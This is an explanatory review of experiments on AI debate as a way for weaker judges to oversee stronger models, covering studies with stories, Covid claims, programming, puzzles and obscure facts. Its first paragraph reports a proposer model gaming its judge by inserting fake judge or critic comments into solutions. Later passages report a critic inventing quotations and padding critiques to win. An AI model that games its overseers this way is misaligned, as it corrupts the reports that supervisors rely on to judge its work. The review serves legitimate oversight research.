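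Without a critic, the proposer soon began to hack the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy held up.

The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems outside the training set.

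| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers, but that is only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the accuracy lasted. Without an answer key, a developer cannot tell when a model's accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy from collapsing is more useful than one that reaches the same accuracy only briefly.

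This supports the fourth premise, at least for mathematics. But it measures only whether final answers are correct, and a truthful model would also have to report honestly what it knows. The critic did not become honest, even in a version where the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. Training still made it as adversarial and nitpicking as a critic told to attack.

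The researchers also had to limit how persuasive the critic could be. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

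When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning, the critic began to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution it was attacking. Letting the proposer reply brought the proposer's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge and no reply.

Kenton and colleagues disagree with Arcadia Alignment about whether the critic needs training. In their preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer were no better than having no critic. This may be because full training puts far more pressure on the judge than choosing among a few dozen samples does, so a fixed critic may stop being enough as the proposer improves. Neither group has tested this explanation directly.

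In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that right solutions were right and wrong ones were wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to judge the solutions accurately when trained to do that itself. They suspect that the judge was too resistant to persuasion, or its verdicts too noisy, for the critic to learn from them.

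## Whether debate helps when the judge is not missing the text

In the 2024 experiment, the judge needed the debaters because it could not read the story. Anthony Fleming tried to reproduce the original result in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a project for a course on AI alignment. Fleming ran Khan and colleagues' released code with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and N set to 1, so nothing selected the arguments for persuasiveness. The run took about four hours, cost around $60 and covered 40 questions in each of six conditions.

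| What the judge had | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 16 | 40% |
| A consultant defending the wrong answer | 13 | 32.5% |
| A consultant defending the correct answer | 39 | 97.5% |
| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Interactive debate | 30 | 75% |
| The full story | 34 | 85% |

The two kinds of consultancy average 65% (Fleming's report gives 57.5%, apparently an arithmetic error). Debate scores 17.5 points higher, but with so few questions the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 32 points, by a rough calculation that is not in the report. Debate, interactive debate and reading the story differ by only a few questions, too few to rank them.

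In the rerun, debate again beat the naive baseline by a wide margin, even without best-of-N. The rerun used the original code and dataset, so it could not reveal a weakness in either. It also had only one level of debater skill, so it did not test the claim about persuasiveness. Fleming had planned to use a Llama model without chat training but could not get the modified code to work in time. Using that model might have shown whether debate works with debaters not trained to be honest.

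### Quotes, arguments and the search for evidence

Without the story, a judge model starts at about chance, so almost any improvement must come from the transcript. The quotes seem to matter most, since judges in Khan and colleagues' test did best with quotes alone and worst with arguments alone. Judges were also less accurate in consultancy when the consultant could not quote the story.

This raises the objection that debate on QuALITY is mainly a way of searching the story. Each debater picks out the passages that favour its side, so a judge who started with none of the text ends up with a short selection of the relevant parts. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from helping the judge check an answer. Kenton and colleagues call the judge's lack of access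 to the text artificial. A person supervising a more capable AI may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

The human judges' mistakes in the 2024 experiment are consistent with this. In 26% of the failed debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Khan and colleagues did not count how often successful debates had the same features, so these figures cannot show that such questions were harder.

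Retrieving evidence is still useful. A consultant can search the story too, but it leaves out the passages that hurt its case, and an opponent supplies them. An AI may also have read far more than its supervisor has time to read, in which case the supervisor lacks the text, as the judge in the experiment did. Khan and colleagues expect practical debates to rely on evidence that the judge can verify, such as trusted sources, simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They add that some of what a model has learned may be hard to cite and hard to check with any tool.

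### The negative results in the appendix

Khan and colleagues had already tried debate without hidden text, in an experiment reported in an appendix. GPT-4 debated and judged questions from ten benchmarks. On nine of them, it was less accurate with debate than when it answered alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. Debate was compared with the best of four ways of prompting a single model, which is a demanding standard, but a method meant to improve answers should at least not make them worse.

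They wondered whether the questions had been too easy, since GPT-4 could answer more than 70% of them unaided. They tried GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. The debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively on these questions, but this was an impression from trying it, and they did not measure it.

Having a model judge debaters as capable as itself tests self-improvement. To test oversight, the researchers had GPT-4 debate in front of a weaker judge, Claude 2. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better after reading the debates than when it answered alone. The researchers attributed this to Claude 2 being too poor at weighing arguments, and they recommended repeating the test with the next generation of models.

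They also point out that a judge with its own knowledge of a subject can ignore the debate, whereas a judge without the story has to rely on it. Hiding the text therefore makes differences between debaters easier to measure. But the paper's main result comes from this setting, the only one of three in which the researchers got debate to work.

### Nine tasks in 2024

Kenton and colleagues compared the settings on a larger scale in 2024, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models (Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B). All four are now far behind current systems. Three tasks hid a text from the judge. Five covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic and had no text to hide. The ninth used images that every model could see.

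Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task but did less well against a judge answering alone. On the tasks with hidden text, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than without the article. Every judge was even more accurate when it could read the article itself, so even a weak model used the information better by reading it than through a debate.

On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 results, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had little or no benefit over having the judge answer directly.

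Part of Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that developers train models to answer questions and seldom to judge debates, and they suggest training models to judge. Asking the judge to reason step by step did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. But a judge's weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because the strongest judge also did worse with debate.

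### People with prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about Covid, which people already have opinions about, unlike the events of an obscure science-fiction story. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave a first verdict, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single consultant, and then answered again.

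Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultancy lowered accuracy most among people with mainstream views, from 63% to 56%. Sceptics improved with both, and debate's final 4.7-point lead over consultancy in that group was not statistically significant.

The comparison is not entirely fair to consultancy. Everyone did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully chosen, although their accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher.

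The debaters also still had more information than the judges, who had to rely on what the debaters told them about the web sources they cited. Factual sources were plentiful, but the researchers often had to search unreliable sites for material that supported false claims. The debater defending the truth therefore probably had better evidence to cite, as in the story experiments.

Rahman and colleagues also tested language models as judges. After debates about Covid, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. When it was told to imitate a participant's background and beliefs, and the debaters also knew about that persona, it was right 78.5% of the time. Only models judged a further 184 claims about climate change. About 79% of those claims were true, so a judge could have matched that score by calling every claim true.

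### Judges that can see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues showed each judge the full problem and a proposed solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. In their version of proposer-critic debate, the critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

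They measured macro-F1 instead of judge accuracy. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the cases deserving that verdict it finds. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "correct" and "incorrect", which penalises a judge for simply trusting the proposer. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 37.5%.

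| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. In an online discussion, a reader objected that macro-F1 also rewards a judge for splitting its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. The researchers replied that plain accuracy had risen by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Claude. Debate helped on both measures, but the gains in accuracy were smaller.

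Debate helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. On a programming problem, for instance, the critic could name an input that made the program fail, and the judge could check this by working through the input. As with a verified quote, the judge did not have to take the critic's word for it. But finding such an input took reasoning about a solution the judge could already see, so the critic did more than retrieve hidden text.

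### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the problem and the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved, and neither held in the other two. The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16–31% of those with one.

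Being better at checking solutions than at producing them does not guarantee that a model will gain from debate. Models were better at checking in all five pairings, but two of the pairings gained nothing.

The researchers describe this pattern as a hypothesis, and their support for it comes from the same five pairings in which they found it. In June 2026 they added mathematics problems, on which gpt-oss did gain from debate relative to consultancy. But its judge did just as well when it saw only the solution, with a macro-F1 of 0.750 against 0.746 after a full debate. Debate therefore helped only by avoiding the harm that the proposer's one-sided defence did in consultancy.

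It is also unclear how much the successful judges checked the critic's opinions. Their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions may explain some of that drop, but the researchers suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it.

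Copying a better-informed critic works as long as the critic is honest. This critic was not rewarded for winning and could agree, so the experiment does not show what would happen with one that tried to mislead. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that, without opposing debaters, the method is more like an elaborate grading procedure than a debate.

### Human and model judges on unfamiliar facts

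In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues returned to debates with assigned sides, but without a source text or verified quotes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known facts from science and technology. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The debater assigned the false statement had to argue that the government had funded exploratory research and then dropped it as unviable, and that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

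Each of 92 people chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched to the correct statement and four switched away from it. Among 80 others who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The evidence that the debate group improved is stronger than the evidence that it ended up better than chance. The group began below chance, and its final 53 correct answers out of 92 are not reliably better than guessing. Two other groups also read debates before a discussion. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people were right before reading the debates and 190 (59%) were right after, which is reliably above chance. The paper does not report these pooled figures. The discussion made little further difference. When the researchers instead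 sorted judges into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 65% of the time.

Model judges had much more knowledge to begin with. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers did not tell them what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
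| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. In another condition, the researchers told each judge to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60%. But when Claude Sonnet 4 had been given a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. The researchers had told it both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind for sufficiently good reasons, so the result may partly reflect how it handled conflicting instructions.

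Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. The models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, but most of the human judges had not. If so, the human judges' gains fit the retrieval objection, even though no document was hidden from them.

### What separates the successes from the failures

When debate worked, the debaters usually had information that the judge lacked but could use, such as a passage, a fact or knowledge of a flaw in a program. Debate tended to fail when the judge was as capable as the debaters and had the same information, or was too weak to use the arguments. Carro and colleagues therefore suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. Human judges don't fit this idea well, since they were probably the furthest behind the debaters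 and still improved, though people differ from small models in much more than the size of the gap.

The gains are not comparable across studies because the studies use different baselines. The 28-point gain for people in the 2024 experiment is relative to a judge who has seen only the question. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues compare each person with their own earlier answer, while Elasky and colleagues use a judge that has just heard a one-sided defence. The tasks also differ, so the contrast between 88% accuracy on stories and 58% on unfamiliar facts does not show how much verified quotes help.

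The "usable advantage" condition cannot explain all of these results either. Elasky and colleagues warn that it does not apply straightforwardly to debates in which both sides have assigned answers. To apply it to the experiment by Carro and colleagues, we would at least need to know how well Claude Opus 4.5 could tell the true statements from the false ones, which they do not report.
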